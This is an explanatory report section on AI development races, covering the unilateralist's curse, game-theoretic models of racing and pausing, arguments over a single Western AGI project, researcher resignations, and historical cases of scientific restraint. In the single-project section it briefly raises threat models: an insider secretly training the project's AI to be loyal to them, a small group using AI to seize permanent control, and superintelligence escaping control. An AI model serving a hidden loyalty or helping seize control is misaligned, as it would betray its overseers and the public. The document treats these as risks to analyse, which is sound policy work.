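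### When developers make the same mistake

Real developers read the same research and use similar tests, so their mistakes are not fully independent. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance that a flawed test misleads every developer, and a further 2 percent chance that any given developer makes a mistake of its own. A single developer then has a 5 percent chance of launching wrongly, but each extra developer adds less danger than it would if all mistakes were independent.

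| Developers | Independent mistakes | Partly shared mistakes | Fully shared mistakes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 21% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 35% | 5% |

Reducing the number of developers therefore helps less if they all think alike, because a single project that relied on the flawed test would be as likely to launch as twenty that did.

A single project is also subject to the unilateralist's curse if it keeps reconsidering whether to launch. If it reviewed a harmful launch every year, with an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly approving it each time, it would have about a 40 percent chance of launching within ten years.

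### Voting and vetoes

Developers can reduce the unilateralist's curse without merging. They could first share their evidence and reasoning. If they still disagreed, each could judge the launch as if every other developer had decided against it. Careful auction bidders reason similarly when they bid less than they think an item is worth.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make a developer, assuming that a launch is as likely to be good as bad and that its value varies about as much as the errors in developers' estimates of it. A lone developer should launch whenever its estimate is positive. If two developers could launch, each should do so only if its estimate is at least 0.54 times the typical error. With four, the estimate should be at least as large as the typical error.

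Another remedy lets developers disagree but stops them from acting alone. Even letting one developer, chosen arbitrarily, decide for all of them would bring the chance of a wrongful launch back to 5 percent, however many developers there were. If five developers voted and their mistakes were independent, the chance that a majority would wrongly favour the launch would be about 0.1 percent, compared with 23 percent if any one of them could go ahead. If mistakes are partly shared, as in the table, voting cannot reduce the chance below 3 percent, because the flawed test would mislead the majority too.

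A vote among those able to launch also leaves out people who could have built the technology but thought it too dangerous to try, which tilts the result towards launching. If one developer intends to launch whatever the result, it can still influence what the others do without accepting any limit on itself.

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite error. Suppose a launch would be good, and each of twenty developers has a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. The chance that at least one blocks it is then 64 percent. This mistake is usually less serious than a wrongful launch, because developers can vote again but cannot reverse extinction. If each year's mistakes were independent of the last, a good launch would pass after about three annual votes on average. But a single developer who always refused could block it forever. Developers may also have motives besides the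 common good, as the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council presumably do when they use their vetoes.

Some people defend acting alone, as in the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues accept that much progress has come from people who defied their contemporaries. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse helped by making them bolder. Both replies are reasonable, and the possibility of extinction adds a third, because all the examples come from actions that humanity survived.

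### The case for and against one Western project

The unilateralist's curse is a reason to have fewer independent decisions, but we can't infer from it what a single developer would do with its power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a more limited merger, in which the United States and its allies would combine their companies' work on AGI. It concludes, very tentatively, that this would do more harm than good.

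A merger would end the race between Western companies, and in most of the earlier models a race with fewer developers is safer. But teams inside the merged project might still compete, and regulation might make the race less intense without a merger. Competition also has some safety benefits, since it gives companies reason to look for flaws in their rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also make safer products where customers can judge safety.

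If all Western developers merged into one, China would still have its own. Suppose there were five Western developers and three Chinese ones, each with an independent 5 percent chance of launching wrongly. Merging the Western five would leave four developers instead of eight, and the chance that at least one launches wrongly would fall from 34 to 19 percent.

By pooling the West's computing power, the merger might increase the American lead and so give the project more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But bureaucracy and less innovation might cancel out that gain. China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan. If the American government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it might also find a pause politically difficult, even with a large enough lead to allow one.

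Preventing theft is another reason for a merger, because anyone who stole a finished system could run it without the developer's precautions. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and it could use the government's best protection. But it would also attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. If it grew very large, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought expects a merger to help more against weaker thieves than against China, which has great resources and would have an even stronger motive to steal from a single project. Governments could also provide or require strong security at several separate companies.

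Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Competing companies have the expertise to expose one another's misconduct, and they want to sell their best systems before a rival does. A single project could keep its best systems for itself, and it would probably work closely with the government. Someone inside the project might secretly train its AI to be loyal to them, and fewer outsiders would be able to detect this. At worst, a small group could use the AI to seize permanent control.

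A government could require a single project to share its models and stay out of politics. Competitors keep a company in check as long as they exist, but these rules would work only while somebody could enforce them against an extremely powerful project. That seems a good reason to distrust a single project whose safeguards are mainly promises.

How much this matters depends on how bad a permanent dictatorship would be compared with extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that several projects would carry a 20 percent risk of extinction and a 5 percent risk of permanent dictatorship, while a single project would carry a 15 percent risk of each. If flourishing is worth 100 and extinction 0, the single project is better only if life under the dictatorship is worth more than 50. Forethought puts the risk from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, which is lower than many other estimates.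 Someone who thinks this risk is much higher, and that a merger would greatly reduce it, could accept the rest of the argument and still want a merger.

Some arrangements fall between a single project and complete independence. A central project could train and safety-test the basic models, then let several companies adapt and sell them. Or developers could remain separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. The second arrangement would stop the most optimistic developer from going ahead alone, while leaving rivals able to expose one another's misconduct, but it would still give the central body great power over who could develop AI. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either approach matters more than the number of projects.

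### The Manhattan Project after Germany's defeat

The American atomic bomb project had no serious rival by its final months, so it is a test of whether a single developer slows down once it is safely ahead.

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, a decision that Bostrom and colleagues say triggered Britain's bomb project. He later joined the Manhattan Project but left in late 1944, having come to believe that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

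Nearly everyone else stayed. Fear of a German bomb had been a main reason to begin the project, but work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. The bomb could be used in the war with Japan, and having it promised an advantage over the Soviet Union. The United States had also already spent years and a great deal of money on it.

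An AI project set up to beat China could find new reasons to hurry in the same way, so its founders could not assume that a large lead would make it pause. They would need to decide beforehand what should trigger a pause and who could enforce it.

The Manhattan Project is an imperfect comparison for a planner without rivals, because the United States was still at war. American leaders also did not knowingly risk extinction for a small gain, since the project's physicists had concluded that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Those leaders might have been more willing to stop if they had thought the test could kill everyone. And one wartime project is too little evidence to tell how often other projects would stop.

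The American monopoly was also short, ending in 1949 when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb with help from spies who had worked inside the Manhattan Project. Having only one Western project did not prevent spies from stealing its secrets, although that does not show that several projects would have been more secure.

### Whether worried staff should leave

People who work at AI companies face a version of Rotblat's choice. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, wrote an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced, titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He concedes that people inside have more information and resources than the public, but thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough. He rejects each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He also writes that he minimised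 warnings about AI for years because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, and asks readers to join efforts like it, so he is recruiting as well as giving moral advice.

The usual argument against a careful developer dropping out is that less cautious people would take over. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel caught between leaving their work to "less conscientious people" and taking part in enormous harm. A company faces the same problem. In the example with twenty developers, the chance of a wrongful launch falls only from 64 to 62 percent if one of them drops out. A careful company's departure might even please competitors that do not believe in the danger, because they would have a better chance of winning.

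Resignations can also change a company's decisions. Suppose five senior researchers put the risk of a launch at 2, 6, 10, 20 and 30 percent, and the company goes ahead if most of them put it below 8 percent. Three of the five object, so the company waits. If the two most worried researchers resign and nobody replaces them, two of the remaining three approve and the company launches, although the danger has not changed. But if the chief executive decides alone and ignores all five, the company loses two researchers and its decision stays the same.

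The argument about replacements is stronger for some jobs than for others. A safety researcher who leaves may remove a check on the company. Someone who makes its models more capable adds to the danger by doing the job well, so a less skilled replacement might be safer.

The blogger Scott Alexander opposes a general campaign for careful people, companies and countries to stop whether or not others do. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks one probably won't happen. In that case, he thinks, humanity's chances would depend partly on how seriously the leading companies took the danger, so some worried people should stay at those companies. Mowshowitz considers this Alexander's strongest point but expects that reasonable calls to stop would help even if the global pause fails. According to a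 reply quoted by Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander's second choice is for the most safety-minded companies to pause together.

Until then, Alexander's fallback plan requires those companies to stay ahead of the others. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that people on every side of a conflict tend to believe they are the good ones, so each side could use the same reasoning to justify racing. Shaya Zarkesh, who used to lead Anthropic's research infrastructure team, made a similar criticism in December, saying that Anthropic's belief that it was uniquely trustworthy had sped up the race and made cooperation harder (Faisal, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*).

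One company may be more careful than the rest, in which case humanity would be safer if it launched first than if it dropped out and a rival launched. But outsiders cannot easily tell which company that is, so a company that wants others to accept this reason for staying ahead should let independent experts examine its systems and safety work.

Resigning from an AI company can influence people outside it. Public attention to AI risk surged after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*, though the resignation was not the only cause, because the heads of AI companies also called for a slowdown that month. Employees can also speak out without leaving, as Evan Hubinger did when he backed Coxon's warning, but this may be risky. In October, three former safety researchers accused OpenAI of firing them for their warnings, and the company denied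 it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026).

Suppose a researcher who stays can reduce the total risk of extinction from 20 to 19.99 percent, while a common rule would reduce it to 10 percent. Resigning is then as good as staying if it raises the chance of the rule by one in 1,000. These numbers are invented, and few researchers could estimate either effect. The hundredth resignation would probably attract less attention than the first, while each one would further weaken a company's safety team. Neither leaving nor staying is therefore likely to be right for everyone.

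Benton left Anthropic to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI. He doubts the public will support slower progress while only the companies can see what their most advanced systems do, and thinks outside assessors can help change that. Joe Carlsmith, by contrast, moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes his new job helping to design the character of the company's AI, Claude.

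Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading company stop its research on more capable models, move the people involved to safety work and products, and resume if no other company follows. The company would lose some of its lead, but it would find out whether its rivals were determined to continue.

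## When developers can hold back together

Rivals may keep going because they want to race, or only because they fear being left behind. Some executives say fear is the reason. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

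An agreement needs an enforcer if each developer would gain by breaking it. If each would rather keep it as long as the others do, they only need good reason to trust one another.

### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

Suppose two developers each choose once between building the technology and holding back. The letters stand for what a developer gets in each case.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
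|---|:---:|:---:|
| Developer holds back | R | S |
| Developer builds | T | P |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets the highest payoff from building alone (T), followed by both holding back (R), both building (P), and holding back alone (S), so T > R > P > S. Building is better for each developer whatever the rival does, so both build, although both would have preferred to hold back together.

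In a stag hunt, R > T > P > S. A developer still wants to build if its rival builds, but it would rather hold back if its rival holds back. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each settle for a rabbit if they expect the others to leave. A joint pause and a race are both stable, because neither developer gains by being the only one to switch. The two companies in the earlier example faced a prisoner's dilemma when extinction counted as −100 and a stag hunt when it counted as −1,000.

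A forum post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, works out how dangerous the technology must be for one game to turn into the other. Let p be the chance that the first launch causes extinction, D the size of that loss and W the winner's gain if all goes well. The loser loses as much as the winner gains, a joint pause is worth zero, and two developers who both build are equally likely to win. The payoffs are then

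R = 0

T = (1 − p)W − pD

P = −pD

S = −(1 − p)W − pD.

P is greater than S unless extinction is certain, so a developer always wants to build if its rival does. The type of game depends on whether building alone beats a joint pause. It stops doing so, and the game becomes a stag hunt, when

p > W/(W + D).

If extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, as in the table (W = 100, D = 900), the switching point is 10 percent.

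| | 5% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both hold back (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Build alone (T) | 50 | −100 |
| Both build (P) | −45 | −180 |
| Hold back alone (S) | −140 | −260 |

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who wrote on social media that restraint could work only if the risk were "well north of 50%". By the formula, that is true only if extinction is less bad than winning is good. Ash also points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so the loser can't retaliate. But the calculation doesn't depend on retaliation, because the developer holds back out of concern that its own launch might kill it.

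### How much trust a stag hunt needs

A developer in a stag hunt still has to guess what its rival will do. With these payoffs, it should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is at least

(1 − p)W/(pD).

At a 12 percent risk, just past the switching point, that chance has to be 81 percent. The required chance falls to 44 percent at a 20 percent risk and 11 percent at a 50 percent risk. Crossing the switching point makes restraint possible, but rivals who distrust each other may need to see a much larger danger before they hold back.

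The switching point does not depend on how bad losing is, because a developer that builds alone cannot lose to its rival. Fear of defeat therefore never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise the trust needed to hold back. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, a developer facing a 20 percent risk would need to be 62 percent confident that its rival would hold back, up from 44 percent.

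If losing is less bad than winning is good, a third game, which game theorists call "deadlock", appears at low risks. For example, if the loser lost nothing, both developers would prefer a race to a joint pause whenever the risk was below about 5 percent, so they would have no reason to seek an agreement.

W and D are also matters of judgement. One reader of the post noted that a leader who would otherwise die of old age might value a successful launch enormously. If W equalled D, the switching point would be 50 percent.

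The post's model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause extinction, which may make restraint look harder than it is. Suppose instead that both projects would eventually be finished and that each carried a separate 20 percent risk of extinction. Two launches would bring the total risk to 36 percent, and a race would be worth −324 to each developer. Holding back alone would be worth −260, so a developer would do better to hold back even if its rival did not.

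### Stopping when everyone can see

Real developers can watch their rivals and respond. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as the more advanced company keeps going, it creates a growing risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Once both have stopped, they can safely keep using what they have built.

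A company gains by continuing as long as the proportional growth in its profit exceeds the hazard rate. In one of the paper's examples, the companies compete for shares of a prize. A company's technology, x, makes the prize it competes for grow as e<sup>βx</sup>, and its share of that prize is

e<sup>γx</sup>/(e<sup>γx</sup> + e<sup>γy</sup>),

where y is its rival's technology and γ measures how strongly a lead affects the shares. Let β be 0.3 and γ be 1, and let the hazard start at 0.2 and grow at a rate of 0.4, so that it is 0.2e<sup>0.4t</sup> at time t.

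When the companies are equally advanced, a small advance raises a company's profit at a rate of β + γ/2, or 0.8. The hazard reaches 0.8 at t = ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.5, which is the ceiling. Beyond the ceiling, a company would want to stop if its rival had stopped. Either company can therefore stop at the ceiling, knowing that the other will see this and stop too.

The floor is the point at which a monopolist, a company whose rival never advanced, would stop. The monopolist already has most of the prize, so further advances add less to its share. It stops when 0.3 + 1/(e<sup>t</sup> + 1) equals the hazard, at about t = 1.9. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, however the companies play, the more advanced one stops between the floor and the ceiling.

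Both points are later than the companies would choose together. If they advanced side by side under a binding agreement, neither would gain any share, so only the prize's growth of 0.3 would count. They would stop at about t = 1.

| Where the frontier stops | Time | Hazard rate then | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Binding agreement | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
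| Ceiling | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

Stopping early fails because the company left behind would continue and take a larger share. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh plot for these values, both companies continue to the ceiling. They don't race forever, because each can observe the other perfectly, but they stop only after running a 78 percent risk of disaster.

### Slow news and doubtful rivals

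If a company learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the rival falls behind during the delay while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a simpler case, in which the hazard is constant and disaster comes after one unit of time on average. Stopping together at once is worth 10 to each company, and racing until disaster is worth about 1.2.

Permanent racing can then persist only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units to arrive on average. The threshold is this high because the gain from stopping together is large enough to make stopping worthwhile even when the news has only about a 6 percent chance of arriving before the disaster, as it does with a delay of 15 units. With faster news, both companies eventually stop, but each would rather the other went first, so they waste time waiting, roughly in proportion to the delay.

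Distrust undermines joint restraint more than slow news does. Suppose each company thinks its rival might be a fanatic who will never stop. If news takes two units of time to arrive on average, the formulas in *Racing to Ruin* give three levels of trust.

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both companies race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Willing companies may stop at once or may race until disaster |
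| Above 17% | An endless race between willing companies becomes less likely as trust rises |

A company at the middle level will stop at an agreed moment but won't stop first, while a company at the highest level finds it worthwhile to stop first. If each company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, the chance that two willing companies race forever is at most about 4 percent.

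The thresholds are this low because the danger in the example is so great. As in the stag hunt, companies need more trust in each other to hold back when the danger is milder. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the middle level would disappear, and companies would race until disaster unless the chance of a willing rival was above 38 percent.

A modest improvement in monitoring might make a fragile truce worse. If the chance that a rival is willing to stop is about 8 percent, the companies can stop together at an agreed moment as long as news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If the news arrives faster, each company prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so the joint stop fails. Restraint becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units, because stopping first is then worth the risk.

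These results depend on the assumptions that stopping is permanent and that the danger ends when development does. If a finished system stayed dangerous, a high hazard would not be enough to make companies stop, because they would face it whether or not they stopped. Only the additional danger from further advances would restrain them.

### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) drops both assumptions. Each company can change its speed at any time, including pausing and restarting. Safety advances at a constant fraction, g, of the companies' top speed. Both companies face a hazard whenever the more advanced company's AI is ahead of safety, and a pause ends the hazard only once safety catches up. Under pure pacing, companies advance exactly as fast as safety and run no risk.

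A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of top speed. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard when AI is ahead of safety | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing |
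| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing |

At a low hazard, the companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so their game is a deadlock. Racing may still be wrong for everyone else, because the model includes only the companies' profits.

In the middle range, pacing together can be stable if each company can respond to the other. Suppose the hazard is 0.75 and, as in one of the paper's examples, the discount rate is 3. If the companies had to choose once and for all, they would face a prisoner's dilemma: pacing together would be worth 0.40 to each, racing against a pacing rival 0.44, racing together 0.36 and pacing against a racing rival 0.27. But a rival that sees a company start racing will race too, so the company that races first gets close to 0.36, less than the 0.40 from pacing together. Pacing together is then stable without an enforcer. Racing together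 is also stable, because a company that expects its rival to race has no reason to slow down.

Above the upper cutoff, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a company in the lead gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The period of safety is worth more to the company than the part of its lead that it gives up.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because companies give up less growth to stay safe. If safety advanced at 90 percent of top speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience also makes pacing easier to sustain, or at least no harder.

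Restraint also has to begin early. If AI is already far ahead of safety, pausing means waiting a long time without growth while still in danger, and the companies may prefer to keep racing. With a hazard of 0.75, two equally advanced companies would choose racing over pausing if the wait were long enough for racing to raise their profits by about 9 percent.

### Why hidden capabilities are dangerous

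AI companies use their newest systems internally before they release them, so rivals may see only what a company could do months ago. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a new capability becomes public and starts to affect profits and danger. A company could then race in secret throughout the lag and keep its lead even after its rival found out and began to race too.

The lag affects whether pacing is stable only at intermediate hazards. Whatever the lag, pacing is unstable when the hazard is low and stable when it is high. With the same numbers as before, pacing holds only if the lag is shorter than about 0.27 units of time, which is a fifth of the average time to disaster when AI is ahead of safety.

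A company might therefore benefit from letting outsiders see its unreleased systems, because this makes its promise to slow down more believable. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR could work inside the company and track its progress. In their model, knowing rivals' capabilities usually reduces the danger, because companies can respond to what they see. It often increased the danger in the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, where teams choose their precautions only once.

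The paper assumes everybody knows how far safety has advanced. Real companies would have to agree on that before they could tell whether a rival was pacing.

### A moratorium between two states

Governments may value winning differently from companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing and a moratorium. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A state that observes the moratorium develops superintelligence completely safely and can still win, but it is less likely to win if its rival races.

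The most important quantity is C, the harm from losing control, measured in multiples of the benefit of a safe win. The table applies the paper's formulas to four cases. In the basic case, the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything. A state that races while the other observes the moratorium raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. In the last case, the stronger state would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice.

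| Case | Both race | Racing and moratorium both stable | Only the weaker state races | Both stop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic case | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | Above 8.9 |
| Racing raises the chance of winning only to 68% | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | – | Above 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the benefit | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | – | Above 5.9 |
| One state is well ahead | Below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

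In the basic case, a moratorium is possible only if extinction is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but for it to hold without trust, extinction must be nearly nine times as bad. Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence narrows the gap between these thresholds, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the winner.

The effect of a clear lead depends on C. If C is above 3.6, the stronger state stops whatever its rival does, and the weaker state then prefers to stop too. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the weaker state takes the 15 percent risk if the leader pauses for safety, and could win.

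Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are probably rising, citing open letters, summits, new safety institutes and opinion polls from 2023 onwards. These are signs of concern, but they do not show how a government would weigh loss of control against defeat by a rival. A government could sign a declaration about catastrophic risk and still estimate C at below 1.

### Whether a state should race

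The usual case for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so a state cannot let a rival build it first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that the same premise implies a race would be extremely dangerous, because a technology that powerful could provoke a war between great powers, escape control or undermine democracy in the country that won. They conclude that states trying to survive face a problem of trust, like the stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

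*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from the racers' view and revises it in two steps. Only the order of the payoffs matters.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

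One added danger is nuclear war. AI might locate an enemy's submarines and missiles, and a country that feared losing its deterrent would have reason to fire early. Another is lost time, since researchers would have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaced it if development went twice as fast. Laws and treaties cannot easily speed up to match. Tests for dangerous capabilities also lose much of their value if a state won't stop when a system fails one.

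They doubt victory because it may be hard to stay far ahead. A small lead might not be enough to defeat a nuclear power. Rivals could steal the leader's model, and AI companies are a long way from being able to keep out a determined state. A rival that saw defeat coming could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

In the last row of the table, racing never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. The revised payoffs therefore weaken the case for racing but don't give a state a reason to stop. Any additional drawback to racing while the rival holds back, such as a small risk of losing control, would turn the game into a stag hunt, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give good reasons to think such a drawback exists.

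In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They think no state can be certain of that, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. They add that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. This is a reason not to start a race on the assumption that one is already under way, but it is weaker evidence about what China would do later or might be doing in secret.

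Cooperation is harder to reach in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). The paper begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated encounters and the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when the model includes existential and other large-scale risks that accumulate over time.

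The threat of sabotage might hold both sides back. Under a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, each state would threaten to disable any project that came close to superintelligence, so no state would benefit from building it alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might give some extra time but doubt that the arrangement would last. Better algorithms would eventually make huge, visible data centres unnecessary. And if defences against cyberattack improved, the only remaining threat might be missiles, which could start the war that the arrangement was meant to prevent.

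### The danger of breakout

Leopold Aschenbrenner, Trammell's co-author on existential risk and growth, made the best-known argument against relying on restraint. In a 2024 essay quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, he wrote that "breakout" from an agreement would be too easy. Governments that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also know that if they fell a few months behind, they might never catch up. Each would be tempted to rush ahead and would fear that the other was about to.

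The stag hunt is only a partial answer to this. A government that puts the risk at 20 percent, and sees extinction as nine times as bad as victory is good, is not tempted to break out, but it may still do so because it expects its rival to. Whether monitoring can calm that fear depends on how much a cheater could achieve before anyone noticed. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, a cheater might need only a few weeks, and a delay in detection that is harmless today would be too long. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore strongest when applied to the last stage before superintelligence, and weaker when applied to an agreement that stops development well short of it.

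Aschenbrenner preferred that the United States build a healthy lead and, if necessary, give up part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that China might go to war before the lead became decisive, and that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. They also doubt that the American government would give up any of its lead for safety, given how little interest it had shown in whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

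Rivals may also disagree about the danger, and one side's optimism can then be enough to start a race that the other thinks is far too dangerous. Suppose one country puts the risk of extinction at 20 percent and the other at 5 percent, with the same W and D as before. The worried country is in a stag hunt and would hold back if its rival did. The confident one expects to gain 50 by building alone, so it builds regardless of what its rival does. Knowing this, the worried country builds too, because it values holding back alone at −260 and racing at −180.

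Sharing evidence might bring the two estimates together. But the confident country could suspect the worried one of exaggerating the danger to slow it down, so it would need to be able to check the evidence itself. The worried country could also offer the confident one a reward for holding back, since avoiding the race would gain the worried country the equivalent of 180 and the confident country would give up only 50. But the confident country would then have a reason to understate its worry.

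Even countries that agree about the risk may find a pause harder to keep as it succeeds in lowering that risk. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety progress lowers it by a tenth each year, it reaches 10 percent after about seven years. From then on, building alone beats a joint pause, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Binder's planner, who cares only about humanity's survival, would wait more than 20 years longer, until the risk was 1 percent. During those years, the rivals would need to be able to catch a cheater quickly enough to respond, or have someone who could stop the cheater.

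## What has been done to slow development together

A joint pause could be useful even if people will eventually build the technology. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will sooner or later gain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. But the conjecture doesn't specify when these capabilities will arrive, and a planner waiting for safety progress only needs to delay the launch. It also doesn't specify their order, so people could still develop the safeguards before the dangerous technology.

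For the same reason, a pause of a few months or years could not refute the conjecture. Earlier attempts at restraint are more useful for showing when rivals manage to wait for one another.

### Recombinant DNA, the atomic bomb and mirror bacteria

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread cancer. Seven months later about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with safety rules. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and riskier work required bacteria too weak to survive outside it. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder,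 made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

The scientists who had to agree were a small community that relied on the same funders and journals. Nobody inspected their laboratories during the pause, but a secret experiment would have brought little credit, because scientists earn credit by publishing. The pause also delayed their work by only a few months. Complying was harder once the potential rewards were greater. In 1977, a San Francisco team competing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the results and repeated the work.

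In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, for an international authority that would control uranium mines and every plant able to make material for bombs. Under the plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but it went no further.

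Checking compliance would have been fairly simple in principle, because any mine or plant outside the authority's control would have been a violation regardless of its owner's intent. The two governments disagreed about what each had to give up, and when. The Americans would have lost their monopoly, while the Soviets would have had to open their territory to inspectors and abandon their own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Neither government stopped work during the talks, and the United States tested two more bombs that July.

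Slowing work on mirror bacteria has been easier. The scientists who warned about them in 2024 asked research funders not to pay for attempts to create them. Few laboratories have the skills to try, and those that do need grants. But no inspectors check these laboratories, and refusing grants would be a weaker safeguard if the work became cheap. The restraint has also hardly been tested, because the work promised few benefits and was still years from success, so researchers gave up little.

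Of the three cases, restraint was easiest where people gave up the least. Three cases are too few to show that this was the deciding factor, but they give reason to worry about AI. Only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, just as only a few laboratories could do Berg's experiments, but those companies would be giving up something closer to what was at stake in 1946.

### Promises and calls for a pause

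At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would probably advocate a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei was more emphatic, saying, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world," as Fudenberg and Koh record. Neither man promised to pause, because neither could get every competitor to join on his own.

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and critics cited that decision against it later that year. The change makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to keep going, since the company that waited alone did worst in the earlier two-company example. But outsiders could have held Anthropic to the old promise without anyone else having to agree.

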